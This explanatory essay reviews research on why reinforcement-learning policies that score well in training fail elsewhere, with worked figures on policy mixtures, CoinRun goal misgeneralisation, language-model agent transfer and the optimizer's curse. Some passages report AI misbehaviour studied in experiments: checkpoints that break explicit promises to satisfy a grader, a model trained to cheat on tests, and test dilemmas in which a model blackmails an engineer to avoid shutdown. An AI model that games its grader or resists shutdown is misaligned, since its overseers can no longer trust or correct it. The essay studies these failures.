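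The winner-takes-all outcome depends on the learning algorithm, ordinary gradient ascent on softmax weights, as well as on the rewards. Natural gradient ascent, a variant that corrects for how softmax distorts the size of each step, still eliminates the weak policy but preserves the ratio between tied policies. With it, the general policy would end with 2/7 of the weight, and the mixture would earn about 0.29 on the test tasks. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls the winner-takes-all tendency "rich-get-richer dynamics".

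### Building the failure on purpose

Barzdukas and colleagues next built real language models that behave roughly like such a mixture. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each question could appear under the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with no other difference. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, which shows which policy the model is using. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

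The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The model soon introduced itself as Alice almost every time. Over five runs, its average accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to 0% under label B. Gemma had answered about 65% of such questions correctly before any of this training, so its accuracy under label A had roughly returned to its original level. Training on label B instead made Bob the dominant name and reduced accuracy under label A to 0%.

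Accuracy under label A didn't double when Alice's share did, because the researchers measured accuracy with the model always choosing its most probable next word, which magnifies small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs where the model sampled its words instead, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The model could have avoided the collapse under label B by learning to be Alice only under label A. Its accuracy under label B would then have stayed at 0.40. The equations exclude this possibility because they give each policy a single weight for all prompts, and the network behaved in much the same way in this experiment. But networks will not always behave this way. *Select and Improve* found that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use different strategies for different problems, in which case a change on one kind of task need not carry over to another.

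Barzdukas and colleagues varied the experiment to see what the effect depended on. These are some of the accuracies before and after reinforcement learning, in percent:

| Version | Tasks used in training | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 40 → 63 | 40 → 0 |
| Larger model (Gemma 3 27B) | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| No labels; reading questions for training, science questions held out | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
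| No names; one policy reasons in English, the other in Chinese | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

Two other small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also fell to zero on the held-out label. The last row is the most informative because the model's output doesn't explicitly state which policy it is following. The researchers rewarded only the final answer, yet the model's use of Chinese on the held-out tasks rose from 40% to 95%, and the refusals attached to the Chinese-reasoning policy came with it.

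A larger version had six labels and twenty policies. Each policy answered under three of the labels and refused under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model almost always used the one policy that answers under all three. The model's accuracy was about 60% under those labels and zero under B, C and E.

In another version, the labels were years. One policy answered questions marked 2024 and refused later ones, another answered up to 2025, and a third up to 2026. The fine-tuning examples were 80% from the first policy, 15% from the second and 5% from the third. Training on questions marked 2025 raised the second policy's share to 81%, and further training on questions marked 2026 raised the third's to 96%. Accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who retrained on each year's tasks and validated on the same year would see a good score every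 time, but the model would fail on the following year's tasks.

The zero for 2027 was inevitable because none of the three policies answers those questions, so changing their weights could not have helped. In the first round of training, the 2025 and 2026 policies did equally well on questions from 2025, but the narrower 2025 policy started with three times as many examples and ended with 81% of the weight. It would have had about 75% if the three-to-one ratio had stayed the same, so this is only weak evidence that training increased its lead. The two-label and six-label versions could not test what happens in a tie because a single policy was best in each.

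All these models fail because the researchers taught them policies that fail. Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions "deliberately simple and artificial" and present them as proof that such failures are possible. They also found it hard to remove several of the artificial features at once. We therefore cannot infer from these experiments how often ordinary training produces a model with a heavy narrow policy and a light general one.

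### Running past the coin

Failures of this kind can arise without anyone deliberately introducing them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents from scratch on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. When tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, they still avoided the obstacles and ran competently to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

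More levels of the same kind would not have fixed this. A follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), used 100,000 training levels, although 16,000 had been enough in the ordinary game to close the performance gap between training levels and fresh levels from the same generator. An agent can thus do almost equally well on both and still run past a coin that someone has moved.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from an agent that simply becomes incompetent in a new setting. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent earns a low test reward while still acting capably, as if it were maximising some other reward. To make this precise, they compare two probabilities for a rollout τ:

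p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here p_agent averages over agents that pursue different reward functions R, p_device averages over policies d with no particular goal, and each η is a prior probability. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its rollouts. On a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while one that had memorised a route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so for the video games Langosco and colleagues relied on watching the agents.

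In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whichever goal is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Another of their games rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce learned to collect keys. When tested where keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to pick up every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

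Sometimes the training tasks don't determine which behaviour would be correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave no indication of whether colour or shape should matter, so a developer who wanted lines and one who wanted yellow things would have seen the same perfect scores.

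The comparison with a mixture is looser here, because a randomly initialised network does not contain a finished run-right policy that training could select. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a special case of the more general behavioural selection model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) draws on the same model, in which selection acts on units smaller than a whole policy, namely the computations inside a network that influence its actions. On that view, the ease of learning a behaviour corresponds to its starting weight in the mixture.

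Different parts of one agent can even learn different substitutes for the coin. PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents, uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The critic predicted the most reward at the end of the level, and a coin in view made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

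### When a few different tasks break the tie

The two behaviours stay tied only until a training task separates them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agent found coins anywhere in the test levels, including places where it had never seen one.

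Sometimes the training tasks must change more than this. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The three-policy example shows how a small difference in training reward can fail to matter in practice. If 1% of the training tasks come from the test distribution, the narrow policy earns 0.99 and the general one still earns 1, so the narrow policy must eventually lose. But at first its logit rises at 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.0875, more than twice as fast as the general policy's 0.2 × 0.185 = 0.037. Its weight climbs to about 90% before it starts to fall, and the general policy catches up only long afterwards. If training stops before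 then, the developer gets the narrow policy with a training score of almost 1, and the only warning is a shortfall of about 0.01, which is easy to mistake for noise.

Information from the test tasks can also help, even without rewards. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* reports that its proposed agent generalised to the right goal when it kept learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information. This requires access to the test levels, or at least to tasks that differ from the training tasks in the relevant way.

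### Strategies that work in every training environment

Adding tasks cannot distinguish between two behaviours that both succeed on all of them. Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on a grader, an automated process that scores responses. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to satisfy the grader will give the same answers wherever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

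To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Both copies then attempted coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

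| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore a better measure than either rate alone.

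Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on 14 coding evaluations where the disagreement was over matters such as the use of double quotes. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers, although the trend's strength varied between evaluations. When the disagreement in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's preference changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

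The effect does not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result shows that reinforcement learning can be accompanied by a large increase in reward-seeking, but not how common this is.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied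 enough.

Variety could have this effect because it reduces the practice that each narrow trick gets. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training steps evenly among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 steps of practice, while a strategy that works in all ten can gain from all 1,000. With a hundred environments, each one-environment trick gets only ten steps, so a general strategy can overtake the narrow tricks even if the model rarely used it at first.

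This is also the usual argument for varied training, and often a good one. Training on many mazes favours reading the walls, which works in all of them, over memorising a route that works in only one. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety favours useful general skills and reward-seeking for the same reason, so success across many training environments does not show which of them a model has learned.

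The favoured strategy keeps working only if the test tasks still contain what it relies on. A strategy that relies on walls, for example, can still work in new mazes. A reward-seeking model relies on a grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect problems where the grader is absent or makes mistakes, or where the model no longer has a reason to satisfy it. They also argue that a wider range of training tasks may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns a high reward on the new tasks too. Both kinds of model would also pass validation tasks with an accurate grader, however many the developer added.

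## How large is the gap for language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent receives an instruction to buy a certain kind of product. It writes searches and clicks as text commands, reading the page that results from each one, until it buys something or runs out of turns. The policy is the language model, which turns everything it has read and written so far into probabilities for the next word. WebShop contains thousands of tasks that share one interface, so it is an environment family, though researchers call it an environment.

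Researchers start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and let it practise in the environment. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the algorithm compares each attempt's return R_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the words in attempts with a positive A_i more probable and those in attempts with a negative A_i less probable. If two of eight attempts succeed with a return of 1 and six fail with a return of 0, A_i is about +1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task, so it has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help.

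### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. They trained each policy in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld (household chores described in text), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). Each test used 90 to 400 tasks, with eight attempts at each task.

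The environments differ in difficulty. Before any of this training, the 7B model scored 67 out of 100 in BabyAI and 27 in ALFWorld, so the table below gives gains over the starting model instead of raw scores. "Home" here is the environment that the policy trained in, and "elsewhere" is the average over the other four:

| Trained in | 3B, home | 3B, elsewhere | 7B, home | 7B, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
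| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |

On average, the 3B policies gained 51 points on their training tasks and 3.3 on other tasks, while the 7B policies gained 41 and 3.4. A developer who expected the full training-task gain to carry over to other tasks would have overestimated it by about 47 points for the 3B policies and 38 for the 7B policies.

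Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's score in WebShop from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues attribute this to better searching, because the trained model picked out the key details of the instruction, while the original tended to paste all of it into the search bar. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on that list.

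That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model trained with the same list and improved in WebShop, from 15.3 to 28.4. Its score fell in ALFWorld, from 13.2 to 4.5, while the 7B model's score there rose slightly. Where performance drops seems to depend on the model as well as on the training.

The agents transferred far better from easy to hard tasks within an environment than they did to a new environment, which changes the commands, the feedback and the knowledge that a task requires. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard ones according to how well the original 7B model did on them. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on hard tasks. In ALFWorld, the 3B model's score on hard tasks rose from 8.0 to 82.0 after training on easy tasks and to 92.9 after training on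 hard ones. The gains were smaller in SearchQA, where the 7B model's score on hard questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1 after training on easy questions and to 27.0 after training on hard ones.

### Does the gain at home rank the policies?

Even if gains shrink elsewhere, they could still put the policies in the right order. One way to check is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n policies whose two ranks differ by d_i, it is

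ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

The table above lists the policies in order of home gain, so their home ranks are 1 to 5 for both models. Their ranks elsewhere are 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 for the 3B model and 4, 3, 1, 5, 2 for the 7B model. The Spearman correlation between home and elsewhere ranks is 0.5 for the 3B model and −0.2 for the 7B model. With only five policies, neither correlation means much, since two random orderings would reach 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time.

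The comparison has two other weaknesses. A gain of 20 points may be harder to achieve in SearchQA than in ALFWorld, and "elsewhere" refers to a different set of four environments for each policy. We can avoid the second problem by fixing the test environment and choosing among the four policies trained in other environments. Suppose a developer needs a 7B policy for WebShop. The policy trained in ALFWorld has the largest home gain of the four and scores 34.3 in WebShop. The policy trained in SearchQA has the smallest home gain but scores 47.1, so choosing by largest home gain gives a selection regret of 12.8.

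For the 7B model, choosing by home gain gives an average selection regret of 7.2 points across the five test environments, which is worse than the 5.8 points from choosing at random. For the 3B model, choosing by home gain helps, with an average regret of 3.0 points against 5.6 for a random choice.

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for every pair of environments and in both orders. This allows a closer comparison, because the two policies from each pair have the same training environments and the same three unseen environments. For example, the policy trained in SearchQA and then BabyAI scored higher in both than the policy trained in the reverse order (45.4 against 38.8 in SearchQA and 89.6 against 89.4 in BabyAI), but it averaged lower in the three unseen environments (27.8 against 32.8).

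Three of the ten pairs have nearly equal average home scores. In the other seven, the policy with the higher average home score did better elsewhere four times and worse three times. Seven pairs are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but choosing by home score here would have been little better than choosing at random.

### When scores elsewhere fall

Most of Xi and colleagues' policies improved slightly in unfamiliar environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that as a policy's score rose in its training environment, its scores in other environments usually fell. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory).

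The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting points. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second also had mid-training, here supervised training on example runs from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each starting point in one environment at a time for 150 steps, with three random seeds. From the second starting point, the score fell in all twelve combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment. The last two columns of this table give changes in success rate, in percentage points:

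| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The environment with the largest home gain caused the largest loss elsewhere, and the one with the smallest home gain caused the smallest loss. The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.8, but there are only four environments.

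The two studies disagree even where they used the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised Qwen 7B's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3, but lowered Llama's from 34.4 to 15.2 with the first starting point and from 38.3 to 30.5 with the second. This may be because the models come from different families, or because Liu and colleagues' models had already practised in WebShop and so had more specific skills to lose. In both studies, training in ALFWorld produced a larger gain in the training environment than training in WebShop did, but a worse average result elsewhere.

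Liu and colleagues tested whether a model forgets more as it learns more by training for longer in the two environments that had caused the smallest losses elsewhere. Doubling the training in Sokoban raised the gain there from about 36 points to 68, and the average loss elsewhere from 3.7 points to 4.7. In SciWorld, 90 extra steps raised the gain from 20 points to about 42, and the loss from 2.2 to 4.0. Both losses were still smaller than the loss from training in ALFWorld, so the amount learned in the training environment does not fully explain the differences between environments. But the longer runs did worse elsewhere on average, so choosing the checkpoint of a run that scores highest in the training environment may mean choosing one that does worse in others.

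### Which environments do less damage?

Liu and colleagues suggest that two properties of the training environment affect how well a policy keeps its abilities in other environments. The first is state-information richness, the amount of information an agent has to process at each step. They measure it by the average number of characters in the text describing the state. The second is planning complexity, the difficulty of composing a long sequence of actions. They measure it by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as the maximum of 50. They calculated both from 128 attempts per environment by the mid-trained model.

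Sokoban and SciWorld score high on both measures, and training on them reduced performance in other environments the least. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, while ALFWorld needs more planning but has short descriptions. Realism seemed to matter less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but the policy trained on Sokoban's abstract grid scored 13.0 in SciWorld, compared with 10.0 for the policy trained in ALFWorld.

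A good fit is easy to find with four environments and two properties identified after the results were in. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The measure of planning complexity is also ambiguous. An agent gets 50 steps whether it fails because it does not know the right commands or because the plan is long.

The evidence for state-information richness is stronger because Liu and colleagues changed it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the state, such as a remark that the wall is blue, without changing the goal, actions or rewards. They call this state randomisation, which resembles domain randomisation in robotics but varies only what the agent reads.

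They tried this with three training environments and both starting points, which gives 15 comparisons in unfamiliar environments. Scores rose in 11, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The largest gain was in WebShop after training in Sokoban, from 15.0 to 24.8. Scores in the training environments hardly changed on average, so the benefit would not have been visible there. When the mid-trained model trained in WebShop, the version with added text gained one point less in WebShop but scored 25.8 in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 for the version without it.

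The added text may have helped for more than one reason. Liu and colleagues suggest, for example, putting a monitor displaying a WebShop page in the ALFWorld house. A policy that trains with such pages and then does better in WebShop may have learned to ignore distractions, or it may just be more familiar with the pages.

### Mid-training and step-by-step thinking

Mid-training helped preserve the abilities it covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, WebShop scores fell from 34.4 to 15.0 without mid-training and from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, ALFWorld scores fell from 25.8 to 10.8 without mid-training and from 21.9 to 17.0 with it.

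The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which was not part of the mid-training. Training in ALFWorld raised the first model's Sokoban score from 12.5 to 14.0 but lowered the mid-trained model's from 14.1 to 9.8. Training in WebShop had a similar effect. A developer who tests for forgetting only in environments that the mid-training covered will therefore underestimate forgetting in other environments.

Liu and colleagues also compared models that write out their reasoning before each action with models that act immediately. These are the results for the mid-trained model after reinforcement learning in Sokoban:

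| | Home gain (Sokoban) | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| Without thinking | +60.7 | 9.2 | 25.8 | 7.8 |

The two policies share a home environment and three test environments, so comparing them is a fair test of selection by home score. Selection by home score picks the policy without thinking, which scores eight points lower on average in the test environments. After training in ALFWorld, the difference was larger in WebShop, where the scores were 30.5 with thinking and 1.0 without.

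Thinking did not always help. When the model without mid-training was trained in WebShop, the version that acted without thinking first did better there and had a slightly higher average elsewhere. Liu and colleagues switched thinking off during both training and testing, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from what the model learned and how much from being able to reason during the test.

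### Training on cases that resemble the test

A developer who knows a test in advance can train on similar cases, which may raise the score without improving the broader behaviour the test was meant to measure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Claude Sonnet 4, a publicly released model. Their test placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

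The model initially misbehaved in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical option, which reduced the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses, with 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

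A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. The model has no opportunity in this data to misbehave in the way the test measures. Even so, three million tokens of it improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The two resulting models were indistinguishable by test score alone, but the one trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

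Most of these experiments used supervised training, which is quicker to run. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. The result matters for selection because developers can infer much less about wider performance from a validation test once they have trained on cases like it.

### Larger models and more environments

Apart from Claude, the models above have 3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained in one or two environments. Developers now often train agents in hundreds of environments, many of them written by other language models. Gains on outside benchmarks can then be much larger than in Xi and colleagues' experiments. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four outside benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the improvement coming from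 the first 500 environments.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) used about 2,000 tasks from synthetic environments and gained 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests of tool use, without losses on the mathematics, science and coding tests that its developers monitored. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that combine several services, such as booking a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time. The model's scores rose from 1.7 to 10.8 on a shopping benchmark and from 14.4 to 23.6 on a test of general assistance. But in the same comparison, some models trained in other synthetic environments did worse than the original Qwen3-8B. EnvACE-8B, for example, scored 2.0 on VitaBench, a test of coordinating services, while the original scored 7.0.

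Gains still shrink as the test tasks move away from the training tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in generated environments and measured the change in its average score at several distances from the training tasks. The model gained 0.56 on held-out cases from the kinds of environment it had trained in and 0.63 on new kinds of optimisation problem. The gains were 0.24 and 0.16 where the structure of the decisions changed or the agent had fewer chances to investigate.

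Some of the remaining shortfall may be due to missing information, as at the fork where the mouse can't see the cheese. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to cross a frozen lake with four controls whose directions change from one environment to the next. Training raised the model's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task in an environment, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth, when it could use notes from earlier attempts. A test that allows only one attempt would show only the smaller gain.

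Adding environments does not always help. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, compared a single model trained on a mixture of environments with separate models trained on each. In text environments, the single model scored 69.5 on average and the separate models 70.4. In image environments, the single model scored 43.2 and the separate models 48.4. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained models of up to 27 billion parameters to use a computer's command line. Filtering the environments for quality, which kept only about 30% of them, made the average gain from reinforcement learning 30% larger on one benchmark and roughly doubled it on another.

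The composition of the training data can help predict performance on outside benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on different mixtures of tools, tasks and databases. As the budget grew, adding new tools and databases became more useful than adding tasks. They fitted a formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the largest runs' scores on outside benchmarks. Its average error was 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. The models learned by supervised training, not reinforcement learning. Fitting the formula also required scores on the outside benchmarks, so the method does not apply directly when the test environments are unknown.

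The clearest example of home scores failing to separate two policies comes from a larger model. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tasks. It includes the instructions, the format of the tools and the way the model keeps track of earlier steps. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, with either one harness or 18, and tested it on new office-style tasks. These are the success rates, in percent:

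| Trained with | Original harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code (an outside harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Before training, the model scored 34.8 with the unseen harnesses, so even the policy trained with one harness kept a good part of its improvement. But a developer who chose between the two 30-billion-parameter policies by their score with the original harness would have picked that one, which led by 0.2 points, and lost 10.5 points with the unseen harnesses. Variety alone was again not enough: for a 4-billion-parameter model, training with all 243 possible harnesses worked less well than training with a balanced set of 18, even though the full set included the test harnesses and the training budget was the same.

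## Why is the winning policy's score too high?

The policy that Bai and colleagues trained with one harness scored 11.7 points lower with new harnesses, so a developer who expected the original score to hold would have overestimated the policy's performance by that much. Part of this kind of error can be luck in the validation run, and the rest comes from the change of tasks. These two sources of error have different remedies, so it helps to write them separately.

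Let Ĵ(π) be a policy's score on a sample of validation tasks, and J_val(π) its true average over the whole distribution that those tasks come from. For the selected policy π̂,

Ĵ(π̂) − J_test(π̂) = [ Ĵ(π̂) − J_val(π̂) ] + [ J_val(π̂) − J_test(π̂) ].

The first bracket is the winner's luck, which tends towards zero as the developer adds validation tasks. The second is the loss from shift, which for any given policy doesn't depend on the number of validation tasks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a similar split to study image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, with another term for the sampling error of the new test set.

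### The best of 20 equal policies

Suppose a developer has 20 policies, each of which succeeds on 70% of validation tasks in the long run. The developer runs each policy once on each of 50 tasks, with a separate random sample of tasks for every policy. The standard error of a score is then

σ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065.

Each policy's score is right on average, but the highest of the 20 is not, because it usually belongs to a policy that happened to get easy tasks. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected best score among K equal policies is

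E[max Ĵ] ≈ 0.70 + κ_K σ,

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 policies, κ_K is 1.87, so the expected best score is about 0.82. The developer expects 12 points more than the policy can deliver, without any shift at all.

| Candidates | κ_K | Expected best score, 50 tasks each | Expected best score, 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
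| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Scoring the candidates on ten times as many tasks reduces the amount that luck adds to the winner's score by a factor of about three. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 100 raises that amount by only a third.

The choice did no harm here, since all 20 policies are equally good and selection regret is zero. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, similarly says that the problem in decisions generally is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad choice. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction depends on whether a decision-maker wants to reduce over-optimism or bad choices.

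The name comes from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, who studied business decisions. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate looks as if it were worth 0.85 on average. If the options really differ, the best one tends to win on merit and there is less luck in its score. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because the original paper had understated the effect:

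| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Expected overstatement, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With 50 tasks per policy, the standard error of each score is about 6.5 points. If three policies have true success rates 6.5 points apart, the winning score will still be about 3.5 points too high. The developer will also pick the wrong policy about a quarter of the time, so luck can cause regret too when the candidates are unequal.

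Even a single candidate can produce overconfidence if the developer keeps it only when it scores higher than the current policy. Suppose a change lowers the success rate by 5 points, and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. The change will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, it looks 7.6 points better than it is, on average, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026).

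Hu and Tang tested the theory on language models that rewrite their own instructions, where each rewrite gives a slightly different policy. The model proposed four rewrites at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of selection questions. The overstatement is the gain on these questions minus the gain on 600 other questions. For rewrites accepted in the first round, it averaged 9.1 points with 16 selection questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The theory predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The predictions match only on average. In one setting with 16 questions, the theory predicted 7.0 points and the overstatement was 12.9.

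The same effect occurs in reinforcement learning, though it is not always large. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to search for new learning algorithms and picked each champion as the best of many candidates. When rerun, the champions scored lower than before on seven of nine tasks, by at most 0.071 on the search's fitness scale, and higher on the other two.

*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring each training method by its best checkpoint could change how the methods ranked. The study tested policies for a simulated household robot at 20 checkpoints per training run, with 100 attempts at each. If all 20 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 59% on average. On a task of moving a plate between racks, among the methods with three training runs, ACT had the highest best-checkpoint score,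 but Diffusion Policy had the highest average over the last five checkpoints, the measure the benchmark reports. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because a policy can also get worse late in training.

### Sharing the validation tasks

Developers usually run every candidate on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores are too high together. Following Hu and Tang's model, we can write each score as

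Ĵ_k = J_val,k + c + η_k,

where c is an error that all candidates share and η_k is specific to candidate k. The shared error moves every score equally, so it cannot affect which candidate wins. If the correlation between two candidates' errors is ρ, the expected best of K equal policies becomes

0.70 + κ_K σ √(1 − ρ).

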